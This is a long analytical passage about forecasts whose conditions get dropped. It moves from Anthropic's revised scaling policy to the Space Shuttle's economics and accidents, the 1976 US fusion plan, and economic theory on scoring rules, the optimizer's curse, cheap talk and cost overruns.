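According to GovAI, another justification was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. This was a serious flaw because the tests left room for judgement, and the people making that judgement worked for the company that a pause would hurt. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had written that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. A less severe consequence makes it easier for Anthropic to answer honestly,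 though it still decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

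A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment to which he should hold the company. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whom he had found consistent. Another commenter disagreed that Karnofsky had been consistent, because he had earlier written a report in favour of if-then commitments. In *We're Not Ready*, in 2023, Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had spent months helping to get such policies adopted. These ties don't make his later argument wrong, and after years of work on such policies he was well placed to see their faults.

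If Karnofsky is right about the warning, the policy always included this condition, but people left it out when they discussed the policy. They shortened "we will pause unless our rivals don't" to "we will pause", and Anthropic's employees seem to have contributed to this.

Zvi examined the remaining commitments in the second part of his *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He concluded that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader asked where Yudkowsky had called it empty in advance, which was a fair question because sceptics' forecasts also need a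 record.

### A costly condition or a failed assumption

The evidence that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because of the cost is circumstantial. The price of idle training chips had risen sharply, and the company was finding it harder to show that its models were below the thresholds. But crossing the threshold that worried it in February 2026 would have required a written argument that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, not an automatic pause, and the company published a report on sabotage risks anyway.

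In the policy's introduction, Anthropic also openly said that this was a change and explained why. OpenAI, by contrast, told senators that its compute pledge had always had the broader meaning. Anthropic also delayed some training later in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it would no longer sacrifice anything for safety.

Anthropic removed the pause before the assumption behind it had failed. It forecast that one developer would pause while the others pressed on, but wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic could have addressed that forecast with a smaller amendment, keeping the pause as the rule and making an exception for when a close competitor has weak safeguards. Karnofsky says the old text already allowed roughly this. Instead, the company made continuing the default, so it has no obligation to wait when it can't tell what its competitors are doing.

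The change probably had several causes. The assumption about rivals was weak, and Anthropic was right to say so publicly. But that weakness justified only an exception, and the company made a much larger change. GovAI's point about incentives partly explains why, since even with an exception Anthropic would still have had to judge the same expensive threshold. The rising cost of a pause probably also contributed.

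### What the amendments show about resources

Anthropic publishes each version, so anyone can see when a condition was dropped and compare the reason given with what happened next, but readers have to look for the changes. Lovely had to correct his article to say that Anthropic had disclosed dropping its promise about future safety levels. The disclosure was in a marked-up PDF linked from the version history page, which didn't highlight the change itself.

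The Roadmap also contains a rare public record of safety projects competing for resources. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of an experiment with extreme security from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted to use "the relevant resources" for its general security improvements. It argued that doing so would bring greater safety benefits sooner.

Anthropic didn't say how many people or chips it moved, or whether it had considered taking them from a commercial project instead. The policy also doesn't record what the security team requested but didn't get. Kahn learned of refused requests for compute at OpenAI only because people inside the company talked to him. Anthropic could refuse a similar request without amending its policy, even if that left the team responsible for a safeguard without the resources it needed.

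## Two older programmes with open records: the Space Shuttle and fusion power

Many of the AI companies' forecasts are for dates still to come, but two American government programmes are old enough for their forecasts to be compared with results. NASA's Space Shuttle last flew in 2011, and every date in the government's 1976 plan for fusion power has passed. The programmes' cost studies, memos and budgets are largely public, so readers can see who knew a forecast's conditions when the government committed or withheld money.

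### What the Shuttle would return at different flight rates

NASA designed the Shuttle to replace single-use rockets. Developing a reusable vehicle costs far more than buying more rockets, so the investment pays off only if the vehicle flies often. In August 1969 the White House's Budget Bureau compared the Shuttle with improved versions of the existing Titan III rocket at five flight rates. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999), a history published by NASA, gives the results.

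| Flights a year | Yearly return on the investment |
|---|---|
| 55 | 9% |
| 45 | 8% |
| 40 | 5% |
| 36 | 4% |
| 28 | 1.5% |

The Bureau wanted a return of 10% a year after inflation, which means that a dollar saved ten years later counts for only 39 cents. Even 55 flights a year would have returned slightly less than that, and this flight rate assumed that the military would double its launches. The table also showed how a lower flight rate would affect the return, for anyone who doubted the highest one.

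At the Bureau's urging, NASA hired economists at Mathematica, a firm founded by the game theorist Oskar Morgenstern. Klaus Heiss led the analysis. Their first report, in May 1971, used a list of missions that required 736 flights between 1978 and 1990, or about 57 a year. According to Woods (2003), NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight had earlier hoped for 75 a year. The report's list combined missions that NASA, the Air Force and a satellite company wanted to fly in a decade that none of them had seriously planned.

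Some NASA staff had been uneasy about such numbers from the start. Robert Lindley, who ran the agency's early economic studies, asked colleagues how much the Shuttle could save. One of them, Joseph McGolrick, later recalled that people told Lindley this was unknowable, or at least unknown without a proper study, but that he charmed them into giving an estimate anyway.

Mathematica calculated that the Shuttle would break even at 39 flights a year. It would cost $12.8 billion to develop and equip, and $4.6 million per flight. The $4.6 million was a marginal cost, the extra cost of one more flight once the system was running routinely.

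The budget office, by then renamed the Office of Management and Budget, wouldn't fund such an expensive programme, so NASA proposed a cheaper design that discarded its fuel tank on every flight. The final report, *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972), recommended a version close to the one NASA built.

| In 1970 dollars | Report of May 1971 | Report of January 1972 |
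|---|---|---|
| Flights assumed each year | 57 | 43 or 52 |
| Flights needed each year to break even | 39 | 25 to 30 |
| Development, vehicles and launch sites | $12.8 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Cost per flight | $4.6 million | About $9.3 million |

The $9.3 million is the report's total launch cost divided by the 514 flights in its smaller programme, so it isn't strictly a marginal cost. Still, the redesign made the main condition look easier to meet, because NASA now needed about half as many flights as it had assumed.

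The forecast depended on satellite makers changing how they worked, as well as on frequent flights. In the 1972 report's figures for 514 flights, launching with the Shuttle costs about $1.5 billion more than launching with a new family of throwaway rockets, once development is included. The projected overall saving of $5.0 billion, before discounting, depends on satellites becoming $6.5 billion cheaper. Mathematica expected the Shuttle's roomy cargo bay to let manufacturers build heavier, simpler satellites, which the Shuttle could later retrieve for repair and reuse.

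Heiss and Morgenstern stated these conditions openly. They put their main conclusion and the minimum number of flights it required in the same sentence, and their list of "crucial questions that remain" began with how much the country would do in space in the 1980s. They also wrote that NASA should introduce a new system only if it could show conclusively what the system was for. But NASA and a military contractor supplied the missions they analysed, and although Heiss and Morgenstern tested many variations, they couldn't show that anyone would pay for those missions.

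### What the budget office knew

William Niskanen, the economist who ran the budget office's evaluation division, said that NASA's mission lists "start at a number that strains credibility and go up from there". Mathematica had defended its assumed launch rate by comparing it with launches in the 1960s. But NASA had generous budgets for the Moon programme in that decade, and the Air Force was about to replace many small spy satellites with a few big ones.

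Donald Rice, an assistant director of the budget office, called the $4.6 million figure "absurd". Costs could also overrun. Apollo's had risen by more than 75% in six years, and a similar rise would take the original Shuttle design above $20 billion. Even Mathematica admitted it was hard to see what level of activity could justify spending that much.

The expected savings on satellites were no more certain. Heppenheimer reports that the satellite users NASA contacted had no interest in having old satellites refurbished, which McGolrick compared to bringing back junk. Communications companies didn't want astronauts to test their satellites in low orbit either, because unfolding the solar panels and folding them up again would add risk. Engineers at Lockheed and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had learned from strings of failures that a reliable spacecraft needs meticulous testing, and the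 savings required them to relax it.

The people who controlled the money had been told the condition, but they had other reasons to continue. In August 1971 Caspar Weinberger, the budget office's deputy director, wrote to President Nixon that officials were cutting NASA because its budget was easy to cut. He argued that further cuts would suggest the United States was giving up its superpower status. He also wanted to keep scientists and engineers employed. Nixon wrote "I agree with Cap" in the margin. The passages of the memo that Heppenheimer quotes mention cheaper space travel but no flight rate.

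That protected NASA's budget, but Nixon did not approve the Shuttle until January 1972. The final Mathematica report is dated later that month, although Heiss and Morgenstern had circulated their conclusions the previous autumn. Officials ignored the forecast's condition. As with Meta's job cuts, the forecast was doubtful but supported a decision that had other attractions.

Nobody was responsible for making the assumed flight rate come true, either. A high flight rate required large budgets for satellites and space missions, but while the government was approving the Shuttle, its budget office was trying to hold NASA to about $3.2 billion a year. In 1973 GAO, the auditing office of Congress, examined NASA's estimates, which by then assumed 581 flights.

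### Dividing the bill by the number of flights

The Shuttle flew 135 times between April 1981 and July 2011, an average of about 4.5 flights a year. It flew most often in 1985, with nine flights. GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) gives NASA's estimate of the average cost per flight in fiscal year 1993 as $413.5 million.

An average cost has two parts:

cost per flight = (fixed yearly cost ÷ flights that year) + cost of one more flight

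The fixed part pays for launch sites, engineers and maintenance crews, which NASA needs whether it flies once a year or fifty times. In the early 1990s the Shuttle flew about eight times a year, so NASA's average cost per flight implies a yearly bill of about $3.3 billion. Suppose $3.0 billion of this was fixed and each extra flight cost $45 million, roughly NASA's estimate at the time.

| Flights a year | Share of fixed cost per flight | Total per flight |
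|---|---|---|
| 57 (planned in 1971) | $53 million | $98 million |
| 43 (lower plan of 1972) | $70 million | $115 million |
| 8 (early 1990s) | $375 million | $420 million |
| 4.5 (average over 30 years) | $667 million | $712 million |

The first two totals are probably too low, since NASA would have needed more vehicles and staff to fly that often. Even so, the same system costs about seven times as much per flight at 4.5 flights a year as it would at 57.

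The forecasts underestimated total spending as well as overestimating the flight rate. Mathematica's $9.3 million per flight is about $35 million in 1993 prices, and the actual cost was about twelve times that. In its busiest years, the 1972 plan allowed $495 million for launches, or about $1.8 billion in 1993 prices, enough for just over 50 flights at $35 million each. NASA was spending nearly twice that much and getting eight flights. The higher spending accounts for a factor of 1.8 in the overrun per flight, and the shortfall in flights accounts for a factor of more than six.

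Some of the forecast flights did not take place because the Shuttle needed too much work between launches. NASA had expected to prepare a Shuttle for its next launch in as little as two weeks, but this took months. The main engines were designed to last 55 missions, but by 1986 engineers had been replacing one of the high-pressure fuel pumps after every three or four missions' worth of use, and the matching oxygen pump after every five or six.

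Other planned flights never happened because there was too little to launch. A low price depended on frequent flights, which needed customers, who were waiting for a low price. After an accident in 1986, the government also took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle. OpenAI's "flywheel" of compute and revenue has the same circular dependence, which makes it vulnerable if one part slows down.

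The Shuttle never came close to 30 flights a year, so its record doesn't refute the claim that it would pay for itself at that rate. At 4.5 flights a year, Mathematica's method correctly shows that the investment doesn't pay. But the yearly bill was also much higher than forecast, so the true break-even rate was probably well above 30. The economists had been open about the uncertainty in demand but trusted the cost estimates far too much.

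### One in 100 or one in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in a joint of one of its booster rockets. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate.

The Rogers Commission found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch the night before. Cold made the seals less effective, and the engineers didn't want to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the boosters had flown. The forecast was far below that. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. Neither group told the senior officials who gave final permission to launch about the dispute or the engineers' temperature condition.

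The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The engineers disagreed about the chance of a failure in the main engines alone. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

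Past launches suggested that the managers were far too confident. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk per launch. NASA replied that the rockets in the study had carried no people, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

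The later record supports the engineers. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39% if the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if the risk was 1 in 100,000.

The engineers' estimate also undermines the economic plan. At 57 flights a year and a risk of 1 in 100, NASA would lose a Shuttle about every 21 months. Over 736 flights it would expect to lose seven, more than the entire fleet of five that Mathematica had budgeted for. Experience would probably have lowered the risk, but the promised savings depended on a safety forecast as well as on demand.

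Feynman also described how NASA's standards slipped. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some O-rings to a depth of one-third of their radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut three times as deeply, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". But the designers hadn't intended the rings to erode at all. NASA didn't understand why the damage varied from flight to flight, so it couldn't rule out worse damage on the next one.

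The rules for the engines' turbine blades changed in a similar way. NASA originally approved an engine for a given running time only if two samples had each run for twice that long without failing. It later applied this rule to separate parts, and then allowed the blades to run for the shortest time after which anyone had found cracks. Eventually it counted a blade as failed only if it broke completely, which none had done.

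Feynman blamed part of this on the launch schedule, because engineers couldn't work fast enough to satisfy the original rules and still launch on time. So the high flight rate that made the Shuttle look affordable also put pressure on its safety standards. (He made an exception for the team that checked the Shuttle's main software. A separate group there tried to find faults as a customer would, and everyone treated an error found in testing as serious.)

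Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep supplying money, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would imply an almost incredible lack of communication with their engineers. He didn't say which was right.

### The foam that hit Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its seven crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, reconstructs how NASA assessed the damage while the crew were still in orbit.

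Engineers used a formula called Crater to predict how deeply debris would penetrate the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The formula had been fitted to tests with pieces of foam no larger than 3 cubic inches. The Board estimated that the piece that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest test piece. Scaling laws require the same kind of extrapolation, but the engineers had no series of steadily larger tests to show that the trend held.

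Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because the formula had overestimated damage in the small tests and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true of small debris, but they didn't show that the formula would still overestimate damage from a piece 400 times larger. The foam had in fact hit the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, which Crater wasn't designed to assess.

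The engineers mentioned the problem in the last line of a slide whose title said that test data indicated "conservatism", a reassuring word in engineering. That line, a low-level bullet point, gave the volume of foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests. When the Mission Management Team, which was running the flight, discussed the analysis on 24 January, it heard a short oral summary that reported no danger to the flight and left out the engineers' main uncertainties.

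Images of the wing could have replaced much of this guesswork. The Board counted three requests for them, and military telescopes or satellites might have provided them. Managers didn't pursue the requests. The head of the Mission Management Team tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the images, found nobody, and dropped the matter. The engineers then had to show that there was a problem before they could get the images they needed to show it.

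Managers had some excuse. Foam had come off the tank on most of the launches for which NASA had usable pictures, and it had never caused the loss of a Shuttle. Some managers also believed the crew couldn't repair serious damage, so a photograph would change nothing. But the Board concluded that if NASA had understood the damage early enough, it might have been able to rescue the crew with another Shuttle, Atlantis, though the rescue would have been risky and rushed.

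A deadline made it harder for managers to take the foam strike seriously. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, after budget overruns had damaged its standing with the White House. The Board found that this deadline influenced managers, who worried about how the strike would affect the schedule for later flights. In July 2003 investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a carbon panel from a Shuttle wing, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

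### The 1976 plan for fusion power

The government funded the Shuttle's development, but the expected flights didn't follow. Fusion researchers didn't get the development money. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and one way to achieve it is to hold extremely hot fuel in place with magnets. In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement: Program Plan*, which set out five funding paths, called "logics", each with its own date for a demonstration reactor, the step before commercial power stations.

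| Funding path | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderately expanding | 2005 |
| Steady research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never |

Like the Budget Bureau's table for the Shuttle, this let funders choose a row and see what they would get. The last row is especially useful because few research teams tell their funders that a given budget may never produce the result.

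Congress came close to choosing one of the faster rows. The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 set the goal of a demonstration plant by about the end of the century and called for fusion funding to double within seven years. But the act only authorised spending, and Congress had to vote the money separately each year. Oil prices fell in the 1980s, the Reagan administration had other priorities for energy research, and the increase never came.

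The budget for magnetic fusion rose from about $320 million in 1977 to a peak of about $470 million in 1984, then fell to about $230 million by 1997. In 1977 prices, the peak was about $275 million and the 1997 budget was less than $90 million. By then spending was well below even the steady level that, according to the plan, might never lead to a reactor. In 1986 the government finished building a $372 million fusion machine at Livermore, California, and mothballed it without running an experiment because there was no money to operate it.

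People remember the forecast dates for fusion power better than the funding those dates depended on. According to an old joke, fusion is thirty years away and always will be. The 1976 forecast did put it 29 years away, in 2005, on the "moderately expanding" path, but that path required budgets that Congress never voted. Anyone who treats 2005 as a missed deadline leaves out this condition. The researchers had stated it in a public document, so they can't fairly be blamed for hiding it. Congress and successive administrations ignored it when they set the budgets, and many later critics seem to have forgotten it.

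Full funding might not have worked either. The plan came from the agency that ran the fusion programme and wanted more money for it, and its dates assumed that future experiments would go well. Some didn't go well. In the early 1980s physicists found that the more strongly they heated the fuel, the less effectively the magnets held in its heat. The government did build the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which was meant to produce about as much fusion power as it took to heat the fuel. In 1994 it set a record of 10.7 megawatts, only a little over a quarter of the heating power. Engineers also still had to find materials that could survive years of neutron bombardment, and show that a reactor could produce enough of its own fuel.

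ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, has had far more money than any earlier fusion experiment. Its partners originally expected to switch it on in 2016, but in 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034. This delay weakens the claim that money was the only obstacle. It is weaker evidence against the 1976 plan than it might seem, because part of the delay comes from dividing the manufacturing among many countries, and because the engineers who started building ITER didn't have the experience that two decades of well-funded reactors would have given them.

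Only the last row of the table has been tested, and it was right, since the United States spent less than that row required and has no fusion power station. For the other four rows, the plan gave dates but no probability of meeting them if the money arrived. A funder who put the chance of a reactor by 1998 at 90% and one who put it at 20% could both have accepted the table, but they would have had good reason to choose different budgets.

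## Why budget contests reward forecasts without conditions

The economists who studied the Shuttle and the planners of the 1976 fusion programme stated their main conditions where officials could read them, but this helped them little. A team competing for chips or money today might conclude that it would do better to leave its conditions out, and it would often be right. Some of the reasons apply even if everyone in the contest is honest.

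### Forecasts that nobody can score

A manager who wants honest forecasts can pay people for accuracy with a scoring rule, a formula that sets the reward from the forecast and the outcome. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives them a lower expected score.

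Squared error is strictly proper. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, and charge the forecaster the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. If the forecaster believes the chance of success is q but reports p, then

expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part disappears only if the forecaster reports q. The second part comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and no report can reduce it.

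This works well for weather forecasts, because the forecast doesn't affect the rain. But a budget forecast affects which project goes ahead. Suppose project A has a 60% chance of success, project B has a 10% chance, and the manager funds whichever has the higher forecast. Only the funded project has an outcome, so only its forecast gets a score.

| Forecaster's report | Project funded | Expected loss |
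|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% (honest) | A | 0.24 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 0.09 |

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy does best by getting the worse project, B, funded instead of the better one, A, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. Lying about A doesn't hurt the forecaster's accuracy record, since nobody finds out how A would have done.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company thinks that solar power has a 67% chance of making a profit and wind power a 40% chance. A reviewer agrees about wind but knows that the chance for solar is only 33%. The company rewards reviewers for improving on its existing forecast. If the reviewer tells the truth, the company invests in wind and the reviewer earns nothing, because the company's forecast for wind was already right. If the reviewer falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the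 reviewer can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast. A reviewer who prevents a bad investment therefore gets no credit, because the company never sees how that investment would have turned out.

Chen and colleagues propose giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by that chance. Suppose the manager funds the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. When the manager funds the less likely choice, its loss counts tenfold. Averaged over the manager's choices, both forecasts now count in full. The expected loss is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 for honest forecasts and 0.63 if the forecaster gives A 5%.

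Firms have good reasons not to do this. If success is worth $1 billion on either project, funding B one time in ten lowers the expected value of each decision by $50 million. Staff may also doubt that executives would fund a project they believed to be worse, and Chen and colleagues admit that the policy is "possibly noncredible". Making the random choice rarer saves money but makes the scores more variable. At a 1% chance of selection, a forecaster's loss is multiplied by 100, so one unlucky result could cost them years of bonuses.

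A company can instead ask one expert for a recommendation and pay that expert a share of the profit. The expert then wants the best project to win, and the company can always follow the advice. But this works only with a single adviser who has no other stake in the decision. Researchers at an AI company may own shares in it, but someone who owns 0.001% loses only $1,000 when the company wastes $100 million, which is little compared with having their own project funded. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with advisers who prefer one decision to another. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the decision-maker compensates these advisers for what they lose when the decision goes against them. A company using this method would have to pay teams whose projects it rejects.

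Conditions make scoring harder still, because a forecast goes unscored if any of its conditions fails. In the earlier example of a 70% forecast with four independent conditions, all four hold only 41% of the time, so a manager can score the forecast at most that often. The manager can score a rival's unconditional 70% forecast whenever the project goes ahead. A manager who wants to hold people to their forecasts therefore has a legitimate reason to prefer the one without conditions, even though it is probably less accurate.

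These results show what forecasters could gain by lying, but not how often they lie. Still, some important forecasts do go unscored. Nobody can test the fusion plan's forecasts for its four faster paths, or any forecast of what OpenAI's Superalignment team would have achieved with the compute it was promised.

### Why the winning forecast is usually too high

Suppose ten projects are equally good and their teams make honest estimates, each as likely to be too high as too low. The project with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the resulting disappointment can be substantial. If errors are normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors with three equal projects and 1.54 with ten (a standard error is the typical size of an estimate's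 error). If each of the ten projects is worth $100 million and the standard error is $20 million, the winning estimate will average about $131 million.

The effect shrinks when some projects really are much better than others, because the best one then often wins on merit. In their 2007 *Correction*, Smith and Winkler replaced some faulty simulation results but kept that conclusion.

A contest also favours forecasts that have lost their conditions by accident. Suppose ten equally good projects each have a 40% overall chance of success and a 70% chance if their conditions hold. Each team reports both figures, but each summary has a 10% chance of carelessly giving only the 70%. An executive who picks the highest headline figure will then choose a project with a careless summary 65% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the ten summaries is careless.

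Smith and Winkler's correction is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects:

corrected value = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = (spread of true values)² / ((spread of true values)² + (standard error)²)

Suppose projects of this kind are worth $100 million on average, and their true values have a standard deviation (the spread in the formula) of $10 million. A bold proposal has a claimed value of $140 million with a standard error of $20 million. Its w is 0.2, so its corrected value is $108 million. A well-tested proposal has a claimed value of $125 million with a standard error of $5 million. Its w is 0.8 and its corrected value is $120 million, so it should win. If the ten projects are truly equal, the spread is zero and every corrected value is the average.

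The method is well established. The statistical blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that a second paper used much the same analysis a year after Smith and Winkler's. But to use it, the manager has to know how uncertain each estimate is, and a proposal's conditions are among the best clues. If a team leaves them out, its standard error looks smaller than it is, so the manager corrects its estimate too little.

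Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, tested how large the effect could be for transport projects. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan and treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random errors with no overall bias and selected the 100 projects that seemed to offer the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than estimated. At 50%, the average overrun was about 30%. When the standard deviation was 40% and only one project in ten was selected, the average overrun was almost 40%.

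The sizes of the errors were assumptions, because nobody had records of what the rejected projects would have cost. Even so, the simulation shows that honest forecasters can produce overruns as large as those in many real programmes. In the simulation, selecting projects by their estimates was much better than choosing at random, even when the estimates were poor. A stricter standard selects better projects on average but increases the disappointment, so a company that responds to overruns by demanding more impressive forecasts will get larger overruns.

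### What an interested team can credibly report

Unlike the forecasters discussed so far, a team usually wants its own project to win, and the executive knows it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a well-informed person can tell a decision-maker who wants something slightly different. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the speaker faces no penalty for a false statement and the listener can't check it.

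In a simple version of their model, a team knows its project's chance of success, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The executive wants to give the project that percentage of its maximum budget, so a project with a 40% chance would get 40%. The team always wants ten percentage points more. If the executive believed exact figures, a team with a 40% chance would claim 50%, so the executive learns not to believe them.

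The most the team can credibly report is whether its chance is below or above 30%. The executive responds with the middle of the range, which is 15% of the maximum budget for a low report and 65% for a high one. A team with a chance of exactly 30% would like a budget of 40%, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which report it makes. Teams below that point prefer the smaller budget and teams above it prefer the larger one, so all of them report truthfully. But a project with a 35% chance and one with a 95% chance get the same money. If the team wants at least 25 points more than the executive would give, it can't credibly report anything at all. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected part of the general proof and confirmed the theorem.)

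The executive in this model isn't fooled on average but gets less detailed information, even from careful teams. If the executive can't distinguish a considered list of conditions from an invented one, a team gains little by working out its conditions properly.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older line of research on verifiable information, which people can withhold but can't falsify. When a condition can be checked, the listener can treat silence about it as a bad sign. If one team attaches a supplier's signed delivery date for its chips and a rival attaches nothing, the executive can ask the rival why. But nobody can attach proof that a training method will still work with a thousand times more compute, and that may be the more important condition.

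Each extra layer of management makes the problem worse. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2002) compares small firms with large hierarchies. Stein calls information hard if others can verify it and soft if a manager can't credibly pass it on, as with an impression of a borrower's honesty. In his model, hierarchies do well with hard information because the people at the top can move money to the best projects. Small firms tend to do better with soft information because the person who has it also decides how to use the money. A manager in a hierarchy has less reason to gather soft information, since the boss can't rely on it and may give the money to someone else.

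Some support comes from banking, where Stein notes that lending to small businesses, which relies heavily on personal knowledge of the borrower, falls markedly after large banks buy small ones. But large banks may simply prefer larger customers. In *Segment information production and the diversification discount*, Garrett examined companies between 1985 and 2003, using spending on research and advertising as a rough measure of soft information. Companies with more of it were less likely to have several divisions, as Stein predicted, but some of Garrett's other results were mixed.

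A researcher's doubts about whether a method will scale are soft information, which is harder to communicate up a hierarchy than a figure like "70%", even when the figure rests on the same private judgement. Stein's model suggests giving researchers a budget they control, so that they don't have to prove every hunch to senior managers. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge could have worked this way for the Superalignment team if the team hadn't needed to argue for its compute at successive budget rounds.

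### Low estimates and the evidence for lying

Some teams go further and give figures they don't believe. The best-known evidence is *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion.

| Type of project | Average overrun |
|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% |
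| Roads | 20.4% |
| All projects | 28% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects and that forecasts hadn't improved in 70 years. They argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true figure and become smaller as forecasters learned. They also rejected optimism as the main cause, because an entire profession was unlikely to stay naive for decades. The remaining explanation was that forecasters lied to get projects approved, although the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't conclusively proved it.

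A common forecasting practice strips an estimate of its conditions. The World Bank called it the "EGAP-principle", for "everything goes according to plan". Forecasters assume that there will be no delays, design changes or difficult ground, then present the result as the expected cost. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, it suggested in its prospectus that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. The estimate was close to the best possible outcome, though an investor could have taken it for an average of the possible outcomes.

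The most direct evidence that forecasts are skewed deliberately comes from interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues summarise. Planners, engineers and economists told Wachs that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner repeatedly lowered a project's estimated cost and raised its expected passenger numbers for a local politician who wanted it built. But these admissions come from a small number of American transit projects, and Wachs called most of his evidence circumstantial.

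Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation undermines the statistical part of Flyvbjerg's argument. Selection alone can push most winning estimates below the true cost. It will keep doing so as long as projects compete on uncertain figures, so the lack of improvement over 70 years isn't evidence of lying either. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, since forecasters may well have lied too.

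The usual rival explanation is honest optimism. Psychologists call one form of it the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go smoothly despite knowing that similar ones didn't. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) considers it alongside deliberate misstatement. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) reports that Flyvbjerg's more recent work treats optimism as the main cause, a considerable change from 2002. Eliasson also suggests that a profession might stay optimistic for decades because optimistic people may be more likely to become project managers and lobbyists.

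Other critics question the data. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* that the planning-fallacy explanation relies on "methodological artifacts". Earlier in the dispute, Flyvbjerg, Ansar, Budzier and colleagues (2018) had objected in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* to studies that mix different starting points or remove extreme cases. The starting point matters a great deal. Eliasson found that the final costs of 276 Swedish projects were on average only 4% above the estimate at the final go-ahead. But in a partly overlapping set of projects, estimates had risen by almost 60% on average between when the projects entered the national plan and when they were ready to build. Since Sweden rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, the early estimate effectively decided whether it was built.

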